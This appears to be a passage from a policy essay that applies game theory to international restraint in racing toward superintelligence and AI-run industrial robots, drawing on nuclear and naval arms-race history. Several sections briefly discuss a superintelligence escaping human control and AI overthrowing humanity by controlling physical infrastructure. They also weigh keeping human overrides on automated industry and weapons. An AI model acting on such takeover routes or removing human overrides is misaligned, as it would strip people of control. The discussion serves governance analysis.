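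Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to sabotage that states could threaten them only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protections that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and they argue that thorough protection would take time and slow a project down. So MAIM works best while projects remain vulnerable. But a project that a rival government can sabotage may also be vulnerable to theft, which governments have good reasons to prevent. Each state would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed and trust its rival not to take advantage.

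A state might also attack prematurely because of poor intelligence, a risk that worries Rehman and his colleagues. If monitors falsely reported a breach in 1% of months, two states that both kept their word would have only a 30% chance of going ten years without a false alarm. If states respond to an alarm by requesting an inspection, a false alarm is a nuisance. If they respond by racing forever, one error ends the agreement, and if they respond with sabotage, one error could start a war.

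Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whatever states called their policy. They recommend measured responses that escalate in steps, along with talks and transparency, to replace the unplanned attacks they would otherwise expect. The comparison is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race between governments that already fear for their survival. It is less persuasive if governments do not yet see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival, because a doctrine of sabotage might lead them to see it that way.

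Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project also relies on threats to a rival's data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. In Plan A, however, inspections would come first, and most of the computers at stake would be in places that both sides knew about. A state that cheated would risk its whole declared industry for the sake of a small hidden one. It would therefore have much more to lose if caught than a state in a standoff without an agreement, which risks only the project it was not supposed to have.

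A state without a leading AI industry gains little from either arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

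## More than two states, and states that are not single actors

Most of the models so far have two players and treat each country as a single actor. But three or even ten states might one day be able to build superintelligence, and the companies, officials and politicians within each state want different things.

### How doubts add up

Suppose that each state restrains itself with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that one defector is enough to spoil restraint for everyone.

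| Number of states | Chance that all restrain | Chance that all of a state's rivals restrain | Reliability each state needs for an 81% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 97.9% |

In the earlier stag hunt, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. With several rivals, the same threshold applies to the chance that all of them hold back, provided that one state racing does as much damage as the single rival did. If a state thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three rivals, so it can still justify restraint. With four rivals the chance is 66%, and it should race. Five states that each thought the others 90% reliable could therefore all end up racing.

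The assumption of independence is too pessimistic, however, because governments see much of the same evidence and watch one another. If ten states all followed the same scientific evidence, and it had a 90% chance of persuading them, the chance that all held back would be 90% instead of 35%. States can also influence each other directly. Reviewing research on nuclear weapons in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), edited by Thomas Maddux and Diane Labrosse, the historian Hal Brands reports the argument that a state is more willing to forgo the bomb if it expects the great powers to keep it from others, because it will not then fall behind its peers. A state that races may also lead others to race, but this does not change the chance that all hold back, since one state racing is enough to rule that out.

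Not every defector undermines restraint. A government with no advanced chips can announce that it is racing to superintelligence without alarming anyone. Restraint depends on how many states could plausibly succeed. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. They expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain if more states have the capability, and cite Armstrong and colleagues, whose model of an AI race usually becomes more dangerous as teams are added.

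### What keeps the group small

A frontier AI model needs thousands of specialised chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Chipmakers depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that cannot buy from these suppliers would need years to replace them.

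Many governments could afford 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, only about 6% of the investment that Alibaba announced for its roadmap to superintelligence. They would also draw some 70 megawatts of power, before cooling. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, since Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research that their agreement would restrict.

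They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to restrain anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It would then only be at today's frontier, and nobody knows how far that is from superintelligence. A two-player model is still a reasonable approximation for an agreement lasting a few years, but a poor one for a halt lasting decades.

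Better algorithms could widen the group. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 after six years. The agreement they propose would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, so by then the limit would no longer prevent such a run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Because algorithms can improve this much, they want to restrict research as well as chips. Chips will also spread, and new suppliers may appear, especially if export controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

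The concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan also creates a risk, because an AI race would make a crisis over the island's disputed status more likely to turn into a war.

### Two leaders against the rest

Two leading states that had agreed to restrain each other would still have to worry about other states. They could jointly deny them the technology, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers colluded because they could share the burden of enforcement and because neither had to fear that the other would exploit its restraint.

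An example with invented numbers shows how a leader could be exploited. Suppose each of the two leaders loses 4 if a third state gets advanced AI, no matter who supplied it. A leader gains 3 in trade and influence if it alone supplies the third state, or 1.5 if both leaders do.

| | Rival refuses to supply | Rival supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader refuses** | 0 | −4 |
| **Leader supplies** | −1 | −2.5 |

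This is a stag hunt. Each leader will refuse if it trusts the other to refuse, but a leader that refuses alone loses the customer and still faces the new competitor. If the customer were worth 6 instead of 3, a leader that supplied it alone would get a payoff of 2, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is therefore easiest when both leaders fear newcomers more than they want allies and customers.

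Coe and Vaynman argue that even two superpowers lack the resources to coerce every other state, so enforcement is feasible only if most states comply voluntarily, as part of a grand bargain. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why many might comply. He treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, which the superpowers can influence with a mix of threats and bribes. A state that wants the bomb only because its neighbour might get it could welcome an arrangement that stopped them both.

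Scher and colleagues propose a similar mix for AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and its members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls and perhaps sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt any project aimed at superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states controlling the chip supply could withhold advanced chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

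A compute haven would be a free rider. It would profit from the business that other countries turned away, while their restraint protected it from most of the danger. States also have a reason to free ride on enforcement. Suppose a state gives up 1 unit to contribute, and its contribution is worth 3 units to all states together. A leader with half of the total stake gets back 1.5 and will contribute, but a state with a tenth gets back 0.3 and would rather leave enforcement to others. This favours a small group of enforcers with a lot to lose, and means they will want to make the rules.

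In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council, although others could join later. Excluded states may object to having to trust two foreign governments with a danger that threatens them too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer. Such a state cannot regulate how companies create models, though its market size or regional influence may give it some say over how they deploy them.

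The objection is weaker against a ban that also binds the leaders, as this one would, than against a slow race, in which the leaders would keep developing AI while everyone else gave up the chance to compete. The leaders could offer the other states compensation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China would each value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of them, so both could gain by agreeing in advance to share. A weaker state might accept a smaller guarantee for the same reason. But once one side had superintelligence, it would no longer have an incentive to share, so the promise would have to be binding, and a weak state could do little to enforce it.

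Some smaller states have more leverage. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes "technological swing states", which have close but unequal ties to the United States and China and can align with either on particular issues. A state that makes chips, or the machines that make them, could refuse to help with joint denial unless the leaders met its terms.

The nuclear precedent gives only qualified support for collusion. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on a data set of superpower reactions to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules, and conclude that joint enforcement has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers came to terms because each had become vulnerable to the other, and they put their larger strategic aims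 ahead of keeping nuclear weapons from other states when the two conflicted. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that Washington still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". If Nuti is right, two states that still hope to beat each other to superintelligence are unlikely to police the rest of the world together until they settle their own race.

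### Players inside the state

The political scientist Robert Putnam thinks "state" should be a plural noun, because the people at the top of a government disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) cites a study of international crises in which leaders disagreed in half of the cases.

Some of the most important players in AI are companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that American companies seem more motivated than their government to develop powerful AI. A company that wins the race would collect the profits but suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Companies also benefit from persuading officials that a race is under way. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

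Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's race from a national one. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected it with wider American capabilities. The American government has since given them more reason to make that connection by awarding military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A president who wanted to reassure China might therefore have to restrain companies that had never taken orders from the White House.

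Putnam describes such a leader as playing a two-level game. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and political advisers sit at the other. The leader has to find an agreement that the players at both tables will accept. In Putnam's terms, a country's win-set is the set of agreements that its domestic players would ratify, and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

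Ratification need not involve a vote. A deal that the legislature approved still fails at home if companies refuse to cooperate with inspectors or an army hides a laboratory. But a formal vote can be hard to win. An American treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. A narrow win-set makes agreement less likely but strengthens a negotiator's bargaining position. During the talks over the Panama Canal, American officials warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

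Putnam also distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. A voluntary defector cheats because it gains by cheating, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma. An involuntary defector meant to keep its promise, but its domestic players would not let it. Inspectors may discover a secret data centre without learning which kind of defection it is, and a government that cheated deliberately may pretend to have lost control of its army or companies. Under grim trigger, the rival would respond to either kind by racing forever. An agreement between states that may not control their domestic players needs some way for a government to correct a breach.

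Domestic divisions can also help cooperation. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national income, Japan promised to pursue 7% growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. A powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the deal helped that minority win. American negotiators invited their counterparts to put more pressure on Washington. The German and Japanese governments acted more than six months before President Carter did, relying only on his promise, which he eventually kept. An AI agreement might similarly strengthen officials who already want more caution. But Germany and Japan risked only some economic loss by going first, whereas the first state to stop developing AI might be risking its independence.

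### Leaders who race or hold back for domestic reasons

Roussel and colleagues call the contests inside a state "nested games". Their example is an American president's party, which has to win an election every four years and may choose short-term policies that go against the country's long-term interest.

Suppose that, in the earlier stag hunt, racing also earns a country's president an extra 1.5 in votes and donations. If the rival holds back, the president now gets 4.5 by racing (3 plus 1.5) and 4 by holding back. If the rival races, the president gets 3.5 by racing (2 plus 1.5) and 0 by holding back. The president therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does, although the country would be better off if both sides held back. If voters instead punished racing, reducing the president's payoff by 2.5, the president would hold back even against a racing rival, although the country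 would then do better by racing.

Japan between the world wars is an example of domestic interests pushing a country into a race. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the American, British and Japanese fleets. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, wanted the treaty partly to save money, and Japan could not outbuild the much richer United States. But Putnam notes that Japan's constitution, as interpreted at the time, gave the military a special role in ratification, and the naval staff opposed the limits. Hamaguchi got the treaty ratified, but a nationalist shot him weeks later. Opponents of the limits then gained ground, and by the end of 1936 Japan had abandoned them. The admirals believed they were serving the nation, but they also stood to gain a larger navy.

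In 1971, domestic interests stopped the United States from racing to build a supersonic airliner. The government had been paying Boeing to develop one that could compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and a Soviet rival. President Nixon wanted to continue, but many people objected to the cost, noise and pollution, and Congress cut off the money while both foreign projects went ahead. Nobody thought that a country without supersonic airliners would be at its rivals' mercy, so the case is weak evidence about whether a legislature would stop a race to superintelligence. It may be a better guide to industrial robots, which also offer commercial advantage and could provoke opposition from the workers they replace.

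## AI-controlled industrial robots: a different game

A country without AI-controlled robots might lose much more than the export sales it would lose without supersonic airliners, because robots can build the factories that make more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the American funder Coefficient Giving, makes this argument most directly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from the claim that an AI able to do any job people do remotely could also operate machinery. At present, an economy has little use for extra machines once it runs out of people to operate them. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would not have this limit, so its output would compound, including its output of drones and artillery shells. Binder writes that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

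The researcher Carl Shulman describes the same prospect in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He says a country that delayed could face rivals whose economies had grown to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of its own.

How much a state would lose by abstaining depends on how quickly robots multiply and how long it holds out.

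### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, monitoring them through cameras and microphones and telling them how to work better. Robots then replace the workers. Eventually, microscopic machines build things at the scale of atoms. The first stage alone might raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from individuals working better, three from firms running better and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

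In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar think, the number of robots could double in about a year. They estimate this in two ways. First, American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice what they produce in a year, so if they produced only more capital, they could double it in two years, and AI management might halve that time. Second, a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night might do $240,000 of work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. New factories would add cost and delay, while cheap AI labour would reduce both, which brings this estimate to about a year as well. They say the note is rough, and an appendix concludes that early doublings would probably take longer, "a few years", while the most recent doubling took six years.

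Binder uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made. Suppose that factories, power stations and robots worth 100 produce new ones at a rate of 80 a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the new ones start work immediately, the stock doubles in about ten months. Binder's own figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* is close to this, at 79% a year with factories running at emergency levels. His estimates vary with the assumptions:

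| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| American production methods of 2017, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | Just over 2 years |
| Producers switch to the methods that allow the fastest growth | 4 to 8 months |

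The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. All of these speeds are for an economy that has already reorganised around making machines. Today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI becomes capable enough. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

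Readers of Binder's series named several things that could slow this down. One expected advanced chips to be the hardest limit, because they depend on a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could afford to overbuild them. The reader doubted that spending more could expand chip production that fast. Electronics also need gold, and another reader estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

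A third asked who would buy these goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Someone replied that governments could use unlimited output in an arms race. If the demand comes from an arms race, the growth that supposedly forces states to race would depend on their racing.

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder says that this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that they may be right. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". That criticism seems fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and his tables contain no evidence about when AI will be able to do physical jobs such as wiring a house.

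### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states begin with equal stocks of robots. One races and doubles its stock every year, while the other restrains itself and doubles it every three years.

| Time | Racing state | Restrained state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 3 years | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 years | 64 | 4 | 16 |

A state that held back alone for six years would be badly outnumbered. But if two states agreed to the slower rate and one cheated, the cheat would have only 1.26 times as many robots as its rival after six months. If the rival found out then and matched the cheat's growth rate, the ratio would stay the same. A delay of several months in detecting cheating might decide a race to superintelligence, but it would matter much less here.

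This depends on the doubling time. If the cheat's robots doubled every month, its lead after six months would be 57 to 1. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. But they expect growth to accelerate gradually, with one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. States would therefore have more time to respond to a breach early in an agreement than later on.

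The injured state can respond only if it already has robot factories to expand, so here too an agreement to grow slowly is safer than a ban.

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. A lead would then widen even if every country raced. But the other countries could trade among themselves and grow as one large economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them combined. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

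The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean forbidding its own companies to make very profitable sales. American AI would be worth most when it had factories and workers to direct, and most of those are abroad. For example, it might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, which would put the robots in Germany. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that a leader could probably do so only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. One reader disagreed, arguing that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might leak them. But he still assumed that the rest of the world would not attack the leader or cut off its trade.

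The spread of technology helps a state that is behind but willing to use robots. It does nothing for a state that refuses them.

Growth on Earth would eventually stop because machines give off heat. By Shulman's figures, humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, and Earth might sustain energy use equal to 5% to 10% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts it receives as sunlight. Energy use could therefore grow 1,000-fold to 2,000-fold, which would take about a decade if it doubled every year. Laggards could then catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to claim the energy and materials of the solar system, a possibility that Forethought takes seriously.

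### Robots and superintelligence compared

Five differences affect how hard restraint would be.

| | Superintelligence | AI-controlled robots |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden advantage | Possibly decisive within months | Small within months, very large within years |
| Shared danger | Loss of control, whichever state builds it | Mostly indirect, through what robots let a hostile AI or a government do |
| Visibility | Outsiders can find large data centres but struggle to tell what they are computing | Outsiders can find factories, mines and power stations but not see who or what controls the robots |
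| Limits and quotas | Difficult if one small advance can change everything | Easier, because half as many robots do roughly half as much work |
| Civilian value | Large, though weaker AI might supply some of it | Large and familiar, such as cheap houses, food and household help |

The shared danger is the hardest of these to judge. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes by which AI could overthrow humanity require it to control physical infrastructure, so rapid robot growth could make that danger arrive sooner. A superintelligence could not do without people, for example, unless it had another way to run the power stations. In that case robots increase a danger that comes from the AI, and a state could reduce it by restraining either the robots or the AI.

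Robots could also make war more likely. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a dissertation that RAND published in July 2026, nearly three years after its author submitted it, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make a state more willing to use force by improving its chances of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefit of fighting. These effects are not guaranteed. In one scenario, robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention. Better weapons can also deter an attack. The author suggests that the United States should use the technology to improve its chances of winning and to mobilise more cheaply, which would make its commitments to other countries more credible.

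Quotas would be easier to write for robots than for superintelligence, but still not easy, because a robotic arm and a self-driving excavator each count as one robot though they do very different amounts of work. States might do better to limit automated industry's electricity use, which also heats the planet. Neither limit would cover the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, in which AI raises output by directing people.

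### Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock?

The large civilian value of robots makes it doubtful that states would want to stop each other from having them. Let b be what a state gains at home by automating its industry, and let r be the advantage it gains over a rival that does not automate, which is also what the rival loses. Each state's robots do harm d to both states, through accidents, pollution or a greater risk of losing control. If mutual restraint is worth 0, the other payoffs are:

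- T (automating alone) = b + r − d
- P (both automate) = b − 2d
- S (restraining alone) = −r − d

Whatever its rival does, a state gains b + r − d by automating. If that is positive, automation is the dominant strategy. But both states are better off when both automate only if b is greater than 2d. With b = 5 and r = 2, the game changes as follows:

| Harm from each state's robots | T | R | P | S | Game |
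|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −3 | Deadlock |
| d = 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| d = 8 | −1 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Restraint is dominant |

Rivalry, r, does not appear in P, because neither state gains an advantage when both automate. In the top row, the states would automate even if r were zero, so a treaty that removed their fear of each other would not stop them. Rivalry makes a difference when the harm is greater than the benefit at home. With d = 6, for example, a state with no rival would not automate its industry, but the advantage of 2 would lead it to automate. If the full harm came as soon as either state automated, a large enough harm would produce a stag hunt instead.

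The value of b may also be different for a government than for its citizens. Binder warns that a state that relied on machines for its revenue and its wars would no longer need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. He compares it to an oil state whose rulers can ignore the population. Full automation might therefore be very attractive to a government but much less so to its citizens, which gives voters a reason to object while they still have some influence.

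### Refusing robots and refusing AI control

Building industrial robots and giving AI control of industry are separate decisions, though people debating "handing industry to AI" often treat them as one. A state could build millions of robots and still require that people be able to stop them. It could also refuse robots and let AI manage every human worker in the country, which might bring the tenfold increase in output without new machines. The danger of losing control depends more on who can overrule the AI than on whether robots or people do the physical work.

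Keeping a human override in factories might slow growth very little. Suppose that safety checks lengthened the doubling time of a robot economy from 12 months to 13. After six years, a state that skipped the checks would have about 1.4 times as many robots as one that kept them. It would have 16 times as many as a state that limited itself to doubling every three years.

In the model above, b and r now stand for the gains from removing the override, and d for the harm this does to both states. If b and r are each 0.5 and d is 3, a state loses 2 by removing the override, whatever its rival does. The same two governments could be in deadlock over whether to have robots, yet each prefer to keep its robots under human control.

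Weapons are different, because a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't. If the military advantage raised r to 4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which removing the override is each state's dominant strategy but leaves both worse off than if both had kept it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre calls a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic for this sort of reason, but he still thinks "circuit breakers" are vital.

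Human supervision would also become scarcer as robots multiplied. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. If the remaining task were supervision, a country could double production a little over four times before it ran out of supervisors. It would then have to check its robots less often, let AI do the checking, or grow more slowly. An agreement to keep overrides would be a small burden at first and a larger one each year. It would also be hard to verify, since a software update could remove an override without any physical change an inspector could see.

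### What countries are doing

The robots that factories buy today mostly weld, lift and assemble, and they do not reproduce. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot manufacturers, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the world's stock grew by 9% in 2025, to a record 5 million. At that rate it would double in about eight years.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
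|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025 and accounted for essentially all of the growth in installations. In 2024, factories worldwide installed 542,000 robots, 295,000 of them in China, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). The rest of the world installed 247,000 that year and about the same number in 2025. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reported that installations in the European Union fell by 11%. But Western Europe has a record 267 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to figures that the International Federation of Robotics released in April 2026.

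Humanoid robots, which could use tools and workplaces made for people, are still a small business. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes pressure to prove that humanoids are efficient in real workplaces.

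China has the most ambitious policy. It began a national robotics strategy ten years ago, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robots "at the heart of its modern industrial system", in the words of the International Federation of Robotics (*China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). The plan directs AI research towards physical uses and calls for technological self-reliance. In several other large economies, trade and industrial policies are encouraging manufacturers to move factories. Those that move to countries with high wages or too few workers have a strong reason to automate.

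The United States responded to China's lead by buying more robots, but Japan, South Korea and Germany bought fewer, when they should have bought more if rivalry with China were driving demand. Labour shortages explain more of the demand than rivalry does. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) gives China's shrinking supply of workers as a main reason to expect further growth. Labour shortages don't explain everything, though, because Japan's population is ageing too and its installations fell by almost a fifth.

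Much of the variation seems to follow ordinary business investment, especially by carmakers. Chinese carmakers and their suppliers installed 38% more robots in 2025. Installations in Brazil also rose 38%, probably because Chinese car companies were building plants there. Installations in South Korea may recover when new investments by its carmakers take effect in 2027 and 2028.

Beijing may still care about security, since a government that wanted only cheap production would have little reason to pursue self-reliance. But Chinese factories bought about 159,000 robots from foreign suppliers in 2025, 27% more than the year before, and domestic manufacturers' share of the market fell from 57% to 55%. Foreign companies were willing to sell China the machines that are supposed to decide the contest.

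This pattern fits deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma. Companies buy robots when they expect a profit, and no large government appears to want a world without robots. But the pattern is weak evidence of what governments would do if robots could copy themselves in a year, because today a country that buys fewer robots loses some productivity but keeps its independence.

If robots began to copy themselves, China would have a head start. In 2024 it had about 2 million industrial robots, some 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the next largest stock. If both stocks doubled every year, Japan would reach China's present number in a little over two years, but China would still have about 4.5 times as many robots as Japan. The Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial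 dominance. An American government that believed this would have a reason to build robots even if it had already won the race to AGI.

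## Past arms races and past restraint

No government has had to decide whether to let a rival be first to build superintelligence or self-replicating factories, so evidence of how states behave under that kind of pressure has to come from older technologies. Historians can only estimate the payoffs, but they can ask the same four questions of each case: what a state stood to gain by going ahead alone, what it stood to gain if both sides held back, whether it could detect cheating by the other side, and what happened.

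### The Anglo-German naval race

From 1898 Germany passed a series of laws to build a battle fleet. Its naval secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, hoped that Britain would make concessions if Germany had a strong navy. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Germany planned to build three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908.

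Mutual restraint would have saved both countries money, but Britain had more to gain because it wanted to keep a clear lead as cheaply as possible. Germany would have had to accept second place and wanted something in return. When Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans asked Britain to promise neutrality in any future European war, and Britain refused. 1914-1918-Online argues that the talks were bound to fail because neither side would sign an agreement that put it at a disadvantage. Tirpitz could also block any deal the German chancellor wanted.

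Cheating was a smaller obstacle, since battleships took years to build and the German parliament voted on their funding in public. Even so, Britain decided in 1909 to order eight dreadnoughts in one year, partly because it suspected Germany of secretly building ahead of schedule. Germany turned out to have built far fewer ships than the Admiralty had feared.

The race slowed without an agreement. Russia was enlarging its army, so Germany spent more on its own army and less on its navy. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 49 battleships and Germany had 29, according to the volunteer-written Military Wiki.

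If racing had been Germany's dominant strategy, Germany would not have slowed its naval building while Britain kept going. Germany could risk falling behind at sea because it still had one of the strongest armies in Europe. A government that expected to lose its independence if another state reached superintelligence first would find it much harder to drop out. Germany also put the money into an arms race on land, so its decision was hardly an example of restraint.

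### The atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" (2022) accepts that they were right to urge this, given what they knew in 1942. But in June of that year Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry needed the labour and materials for other weapons.

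Nobody in Washington could tell that Germany was holding back until late 1944, when American investigators following the Allied armies captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because he no longer saw a reason for it. Almost everyone else stayed, and the following August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

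Of the cases in this section, the Manhattan Project best supports the claim that states race whatever their rivals do. The United States started the project out of fear of Germany but continued it after that fear had passed, because the bomb might end the war with Japan and would strengthen the country against the Soviet Union. The project also continued partly because the government had already built the factories and spent much of the money.

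The United States gained less from building the atomic bomb first than a believer in decisive advantage might expect. It was the only nuclear power for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, yet it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor kept it out of Eastern Europe. For much of that time it had few bombs. Its haste also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole the results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without them.

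### The American-Soviet build-up

In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use this "missile gap" to blackmail the world or to attack first. They urged the United States to build missiles as fast as it could, and it did. In 1961 an intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had about 40. The American army and navy had doubted that there was a gap, but the government sidelined their objections and kept the true figures secret for years.

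In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can become self-fulfilling. A Soviet planner who knew that the Soviet Union had only four missiles would have seen a tenfold American lead and a good reason to catch up.

The world's stockpile peaked at 64,449 warheads in 1986, 40,159 of them Soviet, according to HumanProgress' *Nuclear Arsenals Dwindle*. By then neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could gain much from another thousand warheads, because each could already destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Restraint would have saved a lot of money, and satellites could count missile silos. With those payoffs, two well-informed governments should have stopped much earlier.

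One possible explanation is that they were not mainly reacting to each other. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites Albert Wohlstetter, who denied in the 1970s that the United States had started the race, and Colin Gray, who thought that each country's arming depended on considerations peculiar to it. Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official who works for a think tank that is sceptical of arms control, and the argument suits his side because it suggests that American restraint would have gone unanswered. But it also undermines the idea that rivals force each other to race, because a state that is not mainly reacting to its rival could stop arming without the rival stopping first.

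### Limits on battleships

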